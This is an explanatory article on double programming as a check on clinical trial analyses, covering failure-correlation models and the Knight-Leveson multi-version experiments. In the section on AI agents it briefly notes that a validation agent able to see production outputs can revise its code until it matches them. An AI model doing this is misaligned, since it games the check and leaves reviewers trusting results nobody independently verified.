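# Independent reimplementation and double programming as checks on AI-run analyses

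## What double programming is and how it is done

Double programming is a method for checking computed results. Two programmers receive the same written instructions, and each writes a program for the analysis without seeing the other's work. They compare the outputs, and if these agree, the team accepts the result. Otherwise, the programmers look for the cause, which is either a mistake or unclear instructions. Drug companies, contract research firms and university trial units have long used the method to check the numbers they report from clinical trials. Some people now propose using it to check analyses run by AI systems, with a person or another AI model as the second programmer. However, if both programmers make the same mistake, the outputs agree and the mistake goes into the report.

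Industry papers also use the terms "dual programming" and "independent programming" for double programming. The production program generates the results that go into the report. The validation program, which many companies call the QC (quality control) program, exists only to check the production program.

### From patient records to the trial report

In a clinical trial, doctors give some patients a new treatment and others a comparison, often a placebo (a dummy treatment), and record what happens to both groups. The sponsor, usually a drug company, then publishes or submits a report full of tables. Turning what happened to the patients into those tables takes several steps.

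Doctors at the trial sites, called investigators, copy each patient's data from the medical notes onto case report forms. A central data manager designs the forms and their database, as *The Statistical Evaluation of Treatment and Outcomes* describes for head and neck cancer trials. Forms differ from trial to trial, so programmers first convert the data into a standard layout, the Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM). SDTM has a separate table with fixed column names for each kind of record, such as doses or adverse events, the medical problems that patients have during the trial. The demographics table, for example, has one row per patient.

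From the SDTM tables, the programmers build analysis datasets in the ADaM (Analysis Data Model) format. They add derived variables, which are values calculated from the collected data, such as the change in a patient's test score since the start of the trial or the length of an adverse event in days. The most important analysis dataset is ADSL, which has one row per patient. Finally, the programmers produce the report's tables, figures, and listings, which print individual records line by line. Randall and Coar (2017) report in *Quality Control Programming* that programmers at their contract research firm regularly turn 15 to 25 raw datasets into several analysis datasets and then into 20 to 200 tables, listings, and figures.

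An error early in this chain affects everything after it. The R Consortium, which supports the programming language R, rebuilt the analysis datasets of a public demonstration trial of xanomeline, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. According to its *Analysis Data Reviewer's Guide*, the original dataset had wrong scores for 19 patients. For one of them, it recorded a score of 14 at a visit where the patient had scored 6, because 14 was the score from the visit before. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then ran the trial's analyses on the rebuilt data. The primary result differed from that of an earlier pilot, and the R Consortium's *Minutes 2024-01-05* (2024) attributes this to the discrepancies in the datasets.

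Two documents guide the programming. The trial's statistician writes the statistical analysis plan, which fixes the analyses in advance so that nobody can choose the one that makes the drug look best. A statistician or lead programmer then turns the plan into a specification, which has a line for every variable stating where the data come from, what rule to apply, and what to do when a value is missing. Even so, turning a written plan into code often involves some interpretation, as the American Statistical Association's *Good Analytical Practice* (2016) notes.

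The production programmer and the validation programmer both work from the specification. Randall and Coar suggest that on some projects the less experienced person should write the production program and the more experienced one the validation program, because validation requires examining the data and the logic critically. In university units, the statisticians may do all the programming themselves. *Challenges in implementing model-based phase I designs* describes a dose-finding trial whose rules no existing software could handle. Two statisticians each wrote their own programs for it, because their unit requires such code to be validated before anyone runs it on real data.

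### One variable from specification to sign-off

Safety analyses depend on the first treatment date, in the column TRTSDT, to separate the problems a patient had before treatment from those that came after. The FDA's *Pilot OCE/OOD Standard Safety Data Requests* defines it as the date of first exposure to treatment. The statistical package in JMP's *Determining If an Event Is a Treatment Emergent Adverse Event* classes an event as "on treatment" only if it began on or after the first dose.

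Whoever writes the specification has to settle which records count as a dose. Patients on placebo have dosing records too, but with a dose of zero, since they received no active drug. A workable line would be:

> TRTSDT: the earliest complete start date among the patient's dosing records with a dose above zero, or with a dose of zero if the treatment is placebo.

The R code in *Creating ADSL*, a tutorial for pharmaverse's free trial-reporting packages, implements this rule and uses the same public Alzheimer's data. The production program follows the tutorial. It keeps the dosing records that satisfy the rule, sorts them by date within each patient and takes the earliest. The validation programmer starts from the same rule and dosing table but works in SAS, the commercial package that most drug companies use. Suppose this programmer overlooks the placebo clause and keeps only the records with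 a dose above zero. Gupta and Sabat Stofsel (2025) write in *Does SDTM Validation Really Require Double Programming?* that such slips are the usual source of discrepancies, but they give no counts, and one of them runs a company that sells an alternative to double programming.

Each program now produces a dataset with one row per patient. A comparison routine (PROC COMPARE in SAS, or diffdf in R) pairs the rows by patient number and checks them cell by cell. The result for five patients in the tutorial's data would be as follows. The production dates are real, and the gaps in the validation column are those the missing clause would cause.

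| Patient | Group | Production program | Validation program | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01-701-1015 | Placebo | 2 January 2014 | missing | discrepancy |
| 01-701-1023 | Placebo | 5 August 2012 | missing | discrepancy |
| 01-701-1028 | Xanomeline, high dose | 19 July 2013 | 19 July 2013 | match |
| 01-701-1047 | Placebo | 12 February 2013 | missing | discrepancy |
| 01-701-1057 | Failed screening, never treated | missing | missing | match |

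Every discrepancy concerns a placebo patient, which points to the cause. The programmers reread the specification, the validation programmer adds the clause and runs the program again, and the comparison finds no differences. Had the slip been in the production program, the production programmer would have corrected that instead. Sometimes each programmer has read an unclear line in a defensible way, and then the statistician has to rewrite the line. (Teams differ in how they settle such cases and in how large a numerical difference they let pass.)

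To sign off, the validation programmer records that the comparison passed, for which versions of the programs and on which data. The checklist in *Systems validation* includes writing a validation plan beforehand, with management's approval, that names the people responsible and defines an acceptable test result. Programming often starts while patients are still in the trial, so the team has to validate again on the final, locked database.

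Comparison reports from actual projects are less tidy. In the R Consortium's rebuilt laboratory dataset, the routine flagged the first treatment date, but only because one version stored it as a date and the other as a number. A more substantial discrepancy involved one patient with four adverse events. The site had recorded only the month they started, July 2013, and the original dataset had no duration for them. The specification calls for the first of the month when the day is missing, so the new program gave 88 days for two of the events and 96 for the other two. The team judged the new values correct.

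The check is usually looser for finished tables, where the validation programmer reproduces the content but not the appearance. Schlotzhauer (2010), in *Comparing JMP and SAS for Validating Clinical Trials*, gives the example of a validator who confirms a p-value without copying the table's layout.

Double programming requires operational separation, meaning that neither programmer can see the other's code or output. Companies protect this separation with internal rules. Cytel, a firm that provides statistical services to drug companies, reserves most standard programming tools for the production programmer, because two programs that call the same tool share code. Separation is hard to maintain in practice. Finnemeyer and Phares, in *Next Generation QC Workflow Optimization*, a paper from an industry working group, report that validation programmers typically check their work against the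 production results and sometimes look at the production code. At worst, they write, the validation programmer reverse-engineers the production result, including its errors.

### Rerunning, reviewing and reimplementing

Trial teams can also check a program in ways that take less work, which people outside the field easily confuse with double programming. In *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming*, Gamble, Lewis and colleagues (2023) surveyed British trial units and distinguished independent programming, code review, and having another statistician rerun the existing code. The British medicines regulator accepts several methods, including code review, and does not require a second program.

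Rerunning means a second person runs the same program on the same data. It can show that the reported numbers came from that program, that nobody altered them by hand afterwards, and that the program works on another computer. It cannot show that the program is correct. If the production program lacks the placebo clause, the rerun leaves the same dates missing for the same patients.

In a code review, a second person reads the program but doesn't write one. The reviewer may notice that a filter drops every record with a dose of zero, or may miss this because the line looks sensible to anyone not thinking about placebo. Randall and Coar consider review suitable for simple outputs such as listings, but advise against relying on it to check results that drive important decisions.

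Reimplementation, the core of double programming, produces a second result to compare with the first. The missing dates appear in the comparison report, so nobody has to spot the faulty line. The method requires a second programmer's time, and it can miss differences between programs that a code review could catch. Published SAS code in O'Reilly's *A.3 ADaM Programming Section* takes the first treatment date from each patient's "reference start date" in the demographics table, not from the dosing records. For all nine treated patients printed in the pharmaverse tutorial, that date is also the day of the first dose, so a program using this rule and one using the dosing records would agree. The two rules would give different dates in a trial whose sponsor defined the reference date as the day of randomisation, with treatment starting later. A reviewer who read both programs could notice the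 different rules before any data produced different dates.

### The possible outcomes of a comparison

For any single value, the two programs can be right or wrong in four combinations. The examples take a placebo patient's first treatment date.

| Production and validation program | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | match | Both programs include the placebo clause |
| One right, one wrong | discrepancy | One program omits the clause and leaves the date missing |
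| Both wrong, with different values | discrepancy | One program omits the clause; the other takes the last dose instead of the first |
| Both wrong, with the same value | match | Both programs omit the clause |

A discrepancy prompts the programmers to investigate, but they still have to find the right answer, because either program or both could be wrong. If both programs give the same wrong value, nothing prompts anyone to investigate, and the error passes the check. Zheng, in *Probability of Undetectable Error in Independent Dual Programming Validation*, calls this an undetectable error, but "matching error" is more exact because someone may still detect it by other means. For example, a statistician would probably notice a table with no placebo patients, but probably not a date that is three days too early for a few patients.

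The four outcomes apply value by value. One program can be right for 300 patients and wrong for the one whose record lacks a day, and if no patient in the trial has such a record, the fault goes undetected. Values must also be judged against what the analysis plan intended, not only against the specification. If the specification mistakenly omits the placebo clause, two careful programmers will both reproduce the omission. Randall and Coar list specification errors among the usual reasons why double programming fails, along with programmers who do not question the instructions or do not look closely at the data. Finnemeyer and Phares similarly note that both programmers work from the same plan, specification and source data, so a shared misunderstanding of any of these is hard to detect.

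### When an AI agent writes one or both programs

An AI agent, meaning a language model set up to write, run and revise code by itself, can take either role or both. The steps and the four outcomes stay the same. A second program costs much less, so a team could add one for outputs that now get only a review. Operational separation requires separate sessions with no shared files. The validation agent must also have no access to the production output, since an agent that can see the target values can keep revising its code until it matches them. This separation doesn't guarantee failure independence, which means that one program's failure on an input doesn't make the other more likely to fail on it. Two sessions of one model share all their training and may fill a gap in the specification with the same guess. Two different models may have learned from much of the same code. A person and a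 model have less in common, unless the person uses an AI assistant to write the validation program. The specification also matters more, because an experienced trial programmer knows without being told that a placebo dose counts as a dose, but an agent may not apply that convention. Someone still has to decide which program is right when the two disagree, and sign off on the result.

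## The probability that two separate programs fail together

If two programmers each get 3 values in 100 wrong, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same value about 9 times in 10,000. Engineers make this calculation for spare hardware parts, which wear out separately, but separately written programs usually lack this failure independence. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system takes the majority answer, but their argument applies equally to two programs whose outputs are compared.

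### Unequal difficulty

Let x be one input to a program, such as a single derived variable in a trial, and let t(x) be the proportion of potential programmers whose program would get x wrong. Later authors call t(x) the difficulty of the input. A variable copied straight from the demographics table might have a t(x) near zero, while one with several rules for missing dates would have a much higher value.

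In the model, writing two programs separately means drawing two programmers at random from this population, so that the first draw has no influence on the second. On a given input x, the chance that both programs are wrong is therefore t(x) times t(x). For an input picked at random, the chance is the average of this product over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

> chance that both fail = mean of t²

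Failure independence would give the square of the mean instead. The mean of a square exceeds the square of the mean by the variance, which measures how much t differs from input to input:

> chance that both fail = (mean of t)² + variance of t

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee think is unlikely in most applications. When difficulty varies, programs written in complete separation fail together more often than multiplying their failure probabilities predicts.

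An example with two coins shows how separate programs can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Under one condition each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 0.6 chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so the probability of two tails would be 0.25 if the coins were independent. The actual probability is the average of 0.16 and 0.36, which is 0.26. It is higher because the same condition changes both coins' chances, even though neither coin affects the other.

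The difference is much larger when a few inputs are hard and the rest are easy. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with five inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. A random program fails 0.58% of the time. Independence predicts that two programs fail together about 0.003% of the time, but the true figure is 0.37%, roughly 110 times as high. If the first program fails, the input is probably a hard one, and the second program is then more likely to fail too:

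> chance that the second fails, given that the first failed = mean of t + (variance of t ÷ mean of t)

In the five-input example this comes to 64%. Good programmers can have the same problem if they rarely make mistakes but make them in the same few places, because the mean of t is then low and the variance is large in comparison.

A program's logic can also make some inputs more difficult than others. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes this effect in nuclear reactor shutdown programs. Suppose a flag in a trial dataset is "yes" if any of several conditions holds, and the correct answer is "yes" for nine patients in ten. Each of two programs sometimes treats a condition as met when it isn't, for reasons unrelated to the other's mistakes. These mistakes change the flag only for the one patient in ten whose flag should be "no". The visible errors of both programs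 therefore all fall within that tenth, and they coincide ten times as often as they would if they were independent across all patients.

### A trial with 100 derived variables

The numbers in this example are invented. A trial has 100 derived variables, of which 95 are easy and 5 are hard. A programmer has a 1% chance of getting each easy variable wrong and a 50% chance of getting each hard one wrong. Both programmers come from the same population and work separately.

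| | 95 easy variables | 5 hard variables | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given program is wrong (t) | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0345 on average |
| Expected number wrong in the production program | 0.95 | 2.5 | 3.45 |
| Expected number wrong in both programs | 0.01 | 1.25 | 1.26 |

If the two programs failed independently, both would be wrong on a randomly chosen variable with probability 0.0345², or 0.0012. The true probability is 0.0126, more than ten times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the five hard variables. When the production program is wrong, the validation program is also wrong 37% of the time (0.0126 divided by 0.0345), compared with 3.5% under independence.

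Let s be the share of these joint failures that are matching errors, with the same wrong value in both programs. Then:

> share of production errors caught = 1 − s × (mean of t² ÷ mean of t)

With s at 80%, double programming catches 71% of the production errors, compared with 97% if the two programs failed independently. About one of the 3.45 wrong variables remains in the report, provided that the team resolves every discrepancy correctly.

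The value of s depends on the kind of variable. If a flag can only be "yes" or "no", two wrong programs always agree, so s is 100%. *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, by Kim, Vouk and McAllister, discusses a voting method whose designer assumed that all wrong answers are equally likely. Two wrong programs would then agree only one time in ten on a variable with eleven possible values. But programmers who misread a rule in the same way will produce the same value no matter how many values are possible, so the assumption is too optimistic for errors of interpretation.

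The tolerance can also let errors through. In an example from Kim and his co-authors, the correct answer is 3.5, give or take 0.1. An output of 3.4 is acceptable and an output of 3.3 is wrong, but a comparison with a tolerance slightly above 0.1 treats the two as a match.

### Which program a discrepancy comes from

If the two programmers are equally skilled, then on a variable with difficulty t, the production program alone is wrong with probability t × (1 − t), and the validation program alone is wrong with the same probability. A discrepancy is therefore as likely to come from the validation program as from the production program, however much the variables differ in difficulty.

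In the example, the team can expect only the production program to be wrong on 2.2 variables, only the validation program to be wrong on another 2.2, and both to be wrong with different values on 0.25. Nearly half of the investigations will therefore end with no change to the reported results. A team that always adopted the validation program's value would introduce as many errors as it removed.

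Randall and Coar suggest using a more skilled validation programmer for some projects. If that programmer is half as likely to make an error on every variable, the production program is the wrong one in 72% of cases where only one program is wrong. The share of production errors that coincide with a validation error also halves, from 37% to 18%.

Adding a second validation programmer of ordinary skill has about the same effect, because there is also an 18% chance that both validation programs are wrong when the production program is wrong. If the programs failed independently, that chance would be about 0.1%. The extra program helps only if the team compares all three outputs and investigates every difference. If the team takes a majority vote instead, and the wrong programs agree with each other, the vote on a hard variable is wrong half the time, as often as a single program.

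Eckhardt and Lee found the same limit for larger numbers of programs. In one of their invented examples, five versions would bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion if their failures were independent, but it took seventeen when some inputs were harder than others. Where more than half of programmers would make an error, each additional pair of versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

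### Two different methods

Eckhardt and Lee draw both programmers from the same population, so the same variables are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the two programs to come from different methods, which could mean different languages, tools or kinds of training. Each method has its own difficulty, tA(x) and tB(x). On a given input, both programs fail with probability tA(x) × tB(x), and averaging over inputs gives:

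> chance that both fail = (mean of tA) × (mean of tB) + covariance of tA and tB

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Two programs can therefore fail together less often than independence predicts, which is impossible in the Eckhardt-Lee model.

Suppose method B also has five hard variables in the trial, but not the same five as method A. Each program on its own is as reliable as before. The chance that both programs are wrong is 0.5 × 0.01 on the ten variables that are hard for one method and 0.01 × 0.01 on the other 90. The average is 0.0006, which is about half the figure for independent errors and about a twentieth of the figure when both programmers used the same method. When the production program is wrong, the validation program is also wrong only 1.7% of the time.

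This gain is lost if just one of the five hard variables is the same for both methods. The chance that both programs fail then rises to 0.003, two and a half times what it would be if they failed independently.

An error in the specification is worse still, because t is then 1 for everyone who follows the instructions. If the two methods have no hard variables in common but the specification of one easy variable is wrong, the share of production errors that coincide with a validation error rises from 1.7% to 24%.

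Real programs sometimes show negative dependence. The reactor programs in Bishop's 1995 review included pairs of faults that never made both programs wrong on the same input, because one fault always produced a 1 and the other always produced a 0. Something similar could happen in a trial if one programmer tended to flag too many adverse events as treatment-related and the other too few.

Littlewood and his co-authors nevertheless say in their 2001 review that nobody could justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. The review discusses John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program, in which versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. It treats the Eckhardt-Lee result as the pessimistic extreme, since two methods will always differ somewhat in what they make difficult. If the second method is worse, however, the more diverse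 pair can fail together more often than two programs written with the better method.

Teams planning double programming rarely know which variables each method makes hard to program, though this would be useful to them. Using SAS for one program and R for the other changes the syntax, but both programmers still have to interpret the same rule for a missing date. Bishop's review found that the choice of language had little effect on how many specification and design faults programs shared.

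The tests that programmers run on their own programs before the comparison also affect how many errors the programs share. Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, assumes a fixed list of typical mistakes, each with its own chance of appearing in a program. The expected share of one program's mistakes that the other also contains is the sum of the squared chances divided by the sum of the chances. If each of the 100 variables allows one typical mistake, this ratio is the 37% from the example.

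If both programmers then run the same tests, they remove the same mistakes from both programs, so the number of mistakes falls but the shared proportion stays at about 37% on average. If each programmer removes a different random half of the mistakes, the proportion drops to about 18%. In the worst case, both programmers use tests that remove the rarer mistakes first, leaving those that many programmers make, and the shared proportion rises towards 50%. A validation programmer therefore gains more from devising new tests than from reusing the production programmer's.

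The 37% comes from the invented numbers. Bishop estimates a shared proportion of about 1% from a large collection of solutions to a programming-contest problem, after removing the least reliable programs. The proportion in trial programming could be quite different, because a contest entry does not depend on a specification written for one trial.

A team cannot calculate the proportion for its own trial in advance, because measuring t for each variable would require many programmers to work from the same specification. The models also describe averages, and a particular pair of programmers may share no mistakes or all of them.

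### Estimating the errors nobody found

Capture-recapture estimates how many errors a team has missed, using the team's own records. The name comes from counting animals, where researchers mark and release one catch, then check how many animals in a second catch are marked. *Probabilities in Proofreading* (Pólya, 1976) applied the idea to two proofreaders who read the same book separately. Demographers were already using the estimate for events such as births and deaths, according to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, which credits Deming and Chandra Sekar's 1949 work.

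Suppose that the first reader finds a errors, the second finds b, and c of these are the same. If the book contains m errors in total, the first reader found a/m of them, and also found c/b of the second reader's errors. Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, sets these two fractions equal and solves for m:

> total errors = a × b ÷ c
>
> errors missed by both = (a − c) × (b − c) ÷ c

The formula needs two separate searches for errors in the same program, and double programming provides only one. A trial team could add the second by asking a reviewer to read the production program without seeing the comparison report. If the comparison exposes 24 production errors, the reviewer finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 24 × 15 ÷ 12, or 30. The team has found 27 different errors, so about 3 remain. If the two lists have no errors in common, the formula divides by zero and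 gives no estimate.

The estimate assumes that every error is equally easy to find. In practice, some are easier than others, and both readers tend to find the easy ones. This makes the overlap c too large and the estimated total too small. This is the Eckhardt-Lee effect, with errors in place of inputs and readers who miss an error in place of programs that give a wrong result.

For example, suppose a program contains 40 errors. Thirty are easy to find, and each check finds them 80% of the time. The other 10 are hard to find, and each check finds them only 10% of the time. On average, each check finds 25 errors and the two have 19.3 in common, so together they find 30.7. The formula estimates that 1.7 errors remain unfound, but the actual average is 9.3.

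Assuming that all errors are equally easy to find leads to an underestimate of how many remain, and further checks of the same kind make the underestimate worse. In *Hazards of optimal proofreading*, the true expected number of errors remaining after four readings was at least 2.5 times the estimate in every case examined, and 22 times the estimate in a case that the paper describes as plausible.

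Combining different kinds of checks can reduce or even reverse the bias. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) used data from an experiment in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway signalling programs. In the analysis, 27 students read the code and 36 ran tests.

On the second program, an average of 44% of the readers and 49% of the testers missed a given fault. If their misses were independent, a reader and a tester would both miss 21.7% of the faults. The actual figure was 17.9%, because many faults that were hard to find by testing were easy to find by reading. On the first program there was almost no such benefit, since a reader and a tester would both miss 19.9% of the faults, compared with 19.4% under independence. Two readers of the second program would both miss 25.3%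 of its faults.

With these rates, Pólya's formula gives about 6.7 faults instead of 8 for two readers of the second program, which is an underestimate. For a reader and a tester it gives about 9.2, an overestimate. Pairing a comparison of outputs with a code review might have a similar advantage over running two comparisons, although the railway data come from students and cover only 16 faults.

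Specification errors that both the validation programmer and the reviewer accept are not counted in a, b or c, so they do not affect the estimated number of missed errors.

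## Experiments with human programmers

By the early 1980s, engineers relied on pairs of separately written programs. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two programs and disconnected when their outputs differed by more than a set threshold. Some researchers also proposed running two programs on large numbers of test cases and accepting every answer they agreed on, because working out the right answers by hand was slow and expensive. This amounts to double programming, and it is safe only if two programmers rarely make the same mistake. Two earlier experiments assumed that programs fail independently, and the design of the others did not allow statistically valid conclusions about whether they do. Knight and Leveson (1986) designed the experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* to test that assumption.

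### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of the same program in Pascal. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch a missile against an incoming threat. The decision depends on fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius. For each case the program produces 241 true-or-false results, the last of which is the launch decision.

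All the students worked from one specification, which Knight and Leveson had corrected after an earlier research group ran into ambiguities. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other and sent their questions by email. If a question exposed a flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. Each student got fifteen worked cases for debugging, and the finished program had to pass 200 random cases. The random cases were different for each program, because a shared set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

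Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on one million random cases and compared their results with those of a 28th program, which had already run on several million cases in the earlier group's experiment. A version failed a case if it crashed or got any of the 241 results wrong. The programs were reliable even by this strict standard. Six never failed, the worst failed 9,656 times (just under 1%), and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

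The test for independence starts from the failure rates of the individual versions, p1 to p27. If the versions fail independently, then:

> chance that no version fails = (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − p27)
>
> chance that two or more fail = 1 − chance that none fails − chance that exactly one fails

Multiplying the second chance by one million gives E, the expected number of cases with a coincident failure. If K is the number observed, the test statistic is:

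> z = (K − E) ÷ √(E × (1 − E ÷ 1,000,000))

Under independence, z would exceed 2.33 only one time in a hundred. K was 1,255 and z came to 100.51, which implies that E was about 126. Coincident failures therefore happened about ten times as often as independence predicts. In more than half of the 1,255 cases, at least three versions failed:

| Versions failing on the same case | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
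|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

In their preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that all the common faults involved versions from both universities, which suggests that attending the same lectures does not explain the shared mistakes. They also counted how often each Virginia version failed together with each Irvine version. These pairs come closest to a production and a validation program written by people who have never met. The last column below is the product of the two failure rates, times one million.

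| Virginia version (failures) | Irvine version (failures) | Both failed | Expected under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2,297) | 20 (936) | 325 | 2.2 |
| 8 (323) | 20 (936) | 323 | 0.3 |
| 7 (71) | 12 (427) | 71 | 0.03 |
| 6 (1,149) | 22 (9,656) | 15 | 11 |
| 3 (2,297) | 24 (260) | 0 | 0.6 |

In 126 of the 162 such pairs, the two versions never failed on the same case. In a few of the others, one version failed on every case that the other did. For example, version 20 was wrong whenever version 8 was.

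### Why different programs failed on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Most of the faults found in only one program were slips. One programmer typed the wrong index in a function call, and the program failed 1,297 times.

The shared faults were more obscure and came from misunderstandings of mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but because computers round numbers, they gave different answers in borderline cases. Other programmers tested whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This omission caused 231 failures in one version but only 37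 of the same failures in another, because the surrounding code was different.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that some of the coincident failures occurred because programmers had made equivalent logical errors, as with the 180 degrees. They attributed these errors to some parts of the problem being harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee had assumed in their model. In a questionnaire, the students also named much the same parts as the most difficult.

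In other cases, programs failed on the same inputs because of errors that looked unrelated, some of them in quite different parts of the programs. Certain inputs are special cases that cause difficulty at several points in the calculation. Three echoes in a straight line, for example, could cause errors in one program's angle calculation and another's circle calculation. The researchers concluded that minor changes in how the programmers work would do little to prevent these shared failures.

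Many of these special cases are very narrow, which helps to explain why the programs had passed their entry tests. In an experiment described in Knight's (1987) progress report to NASA, *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, the researchers took inputs that had caused a failure, moved each radar point by a thousandth of a unit on a scale from −40 to 40, and ran the same program again. For four of the seven faults they studied, this shift made practically all the failures disappear.

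### The objections and the reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections one by one and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after publishing their first results.

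Avizienis called Knight and Leveson's development process casual and their participants "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson replied that they had let the programmers choose their own methods, and that the resulting programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA programmers were also students, although they worked in pairs and drew a salary. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience had faults whose failures coincided with those of a Virginia student with no professional experience. One such pair cannot show that professionals would have done no better. All the experiments of the time used students, and the objection remains open.

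The critics also considered 200 test cases far too few. Knight and Leveson agreed that 200 would be too few for life-critical software, but the students had already tested their own programs, and the 200 cases only screened out unsuitable ones. More testing might not have helped much. In a study of eight versions by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. The critics' own UCLA data also suggest that shared faults are more likely to survive debugging, though the numbers are small. There was one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, and another among the five that testing exposed afterwards.

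Critics also complained that the problem was too small, since its specification ran to six pages and the one in UCLA's latest experiment ran to 64. Knight and Leveson pointed out that both programs were tiny by industrial standards. The UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed the algorithms and even some intermediate results, as trial specifications often do, and this left the programmers less room to differ.

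Finally, the critics maintained that their own experiments had shown few shared errors. Knight and Leveson replied, convincingly, that those experiments had counted identical faults in the code rather than failures on the same input, and had not tested for independence. Another of the critics' objections has more force for double programming. Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a coincident failure does harm only if the wrong results are similar. Knight and Leveson rejected this because a control system that cannot produce an answer has also failed. In a trial, however, comparing the two programs' results would expose the error if the wrong values differed.

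### Two later experiments on one problem

In 1985, NASA had 20 pairs of graduate students at four universities each write a program that estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may be broken. Seven of the 20 versions passed every one of more than 900,000 test cases, and up to eight versions failed on the same case. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the NASA group, which included one of their critics, also had to reject the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, a study of 20 redundant programs, likewise found that both related and unrelated errors caused programs to fail on the same input.

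Seventeen years after the NASA project, 34 teams of four undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote the same program in C from a corrected specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) compared the two projects in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Lyu was another of the critics Knight and Leveson had answered.

Some of the mistakes were the same in both decades. The program has to cut each sensor reading down to 12 bits before using it, and eleven of the NASA teams and four of the Hong Kong teams left this step out. The most frequent shared faults in both projects were in the display, which was the easiest part of the program and was clearly specified. Cai and colleagues think the programmers paid it too little attention.

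The acceptance test removed these faults. In a final run of 100,000 random cases, 30 of the 34 Hong Kong versions never failed, and the other four failed 4,731 times in total. Exactly two versions failed together in 57 cases, and more than two never did. If the four versions failed independently, their failure counts would imply about 63 such cases, so the total gives no sign of dependence. Some pairs were further from the expected count. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, compared with 8 expected under independence, and versions 22 and 29 never failed together, compared with 17 expected.

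Version 34 was involved in all 57 coincident failures. It was the worst program of the set, and its code had an intermediate result hard-coded to fit one test case. Cai and colleagues credit the improvement over the NASA project to the stable specification, cleaner procedures and better training. Only four versions failed, which is too few to tell which of these mattered.

### Hatton's case for several versions

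The software researcher Les Hatton argued that several versions of a program can be worth having even if they do not fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus adopt this view in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which repeats the Knight-Leveson experiment with AI agents. The failures were again correlated, but majority voting still reduced them.

The data from human programmers support Hatton. In the Knight-Leveson experiment, a single version failed on about 700 cases in a million, and a majority vote of three versions failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. Correlated failures removed most of the theoretical gain, but voting still reduced failures seventeenfold. In the NASA project, voting reduced the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

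Cai and colleagues first estimated the gain from three versions at about 15,000-fold, which is too high. They counted each coincident failure once across all 5,984 possible trios, but each pair of versions belongs to 32 trios. Counting all of these gives a gain of roughly 460-fold, which is still large. Nobody in these experiments measured what the same effort would have achieved if one team had spent it testing a single program more thoroughly.

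### Comparing two outputs instead of voting

In the Knight-Leveson experiment, a Virginia version failed on 433 cases in a million on average, and a randomly chosen Irvine version failed on 11 of the same cases, or 2.5%. If double programming had used the Virginia version for production and the Irvine version as the check, comparing their outputs would have exposed at least 97% of the Virginia version's failures. The true share may be higher, because some of the 11 pairs of wrong outputs may have differed.

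If errors were independent, the overlap would have been under 0.1%, so the dependence is strong, but the check still catches nearly everything. It lets through 11 wrong results in a million, compared with 40 for a vote of three, but the team has to investigate about 1,250 discrepancies.

The comparison can also expose a fault that the two programs share. Susan Brilliant and Knight examined this method, which they called comparison testing, in the 1987 report to NASA. Faults that caused exactly the same failures in two versions were very rare. Far more often, two faults gave the same wrong answer on some inputs, but only one version failed on others. In the case of the forgotten 180 degrees, comparing the two versions would produce a discrepancy on each of the 194 cases where only the first one failed. Once its programmer had repaired it, the other version's 37 failures would appear as discrepancies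 too. This works only if the team repeats the comparison after every correction and looks for the cause of a discrepancy instead of patching the value.

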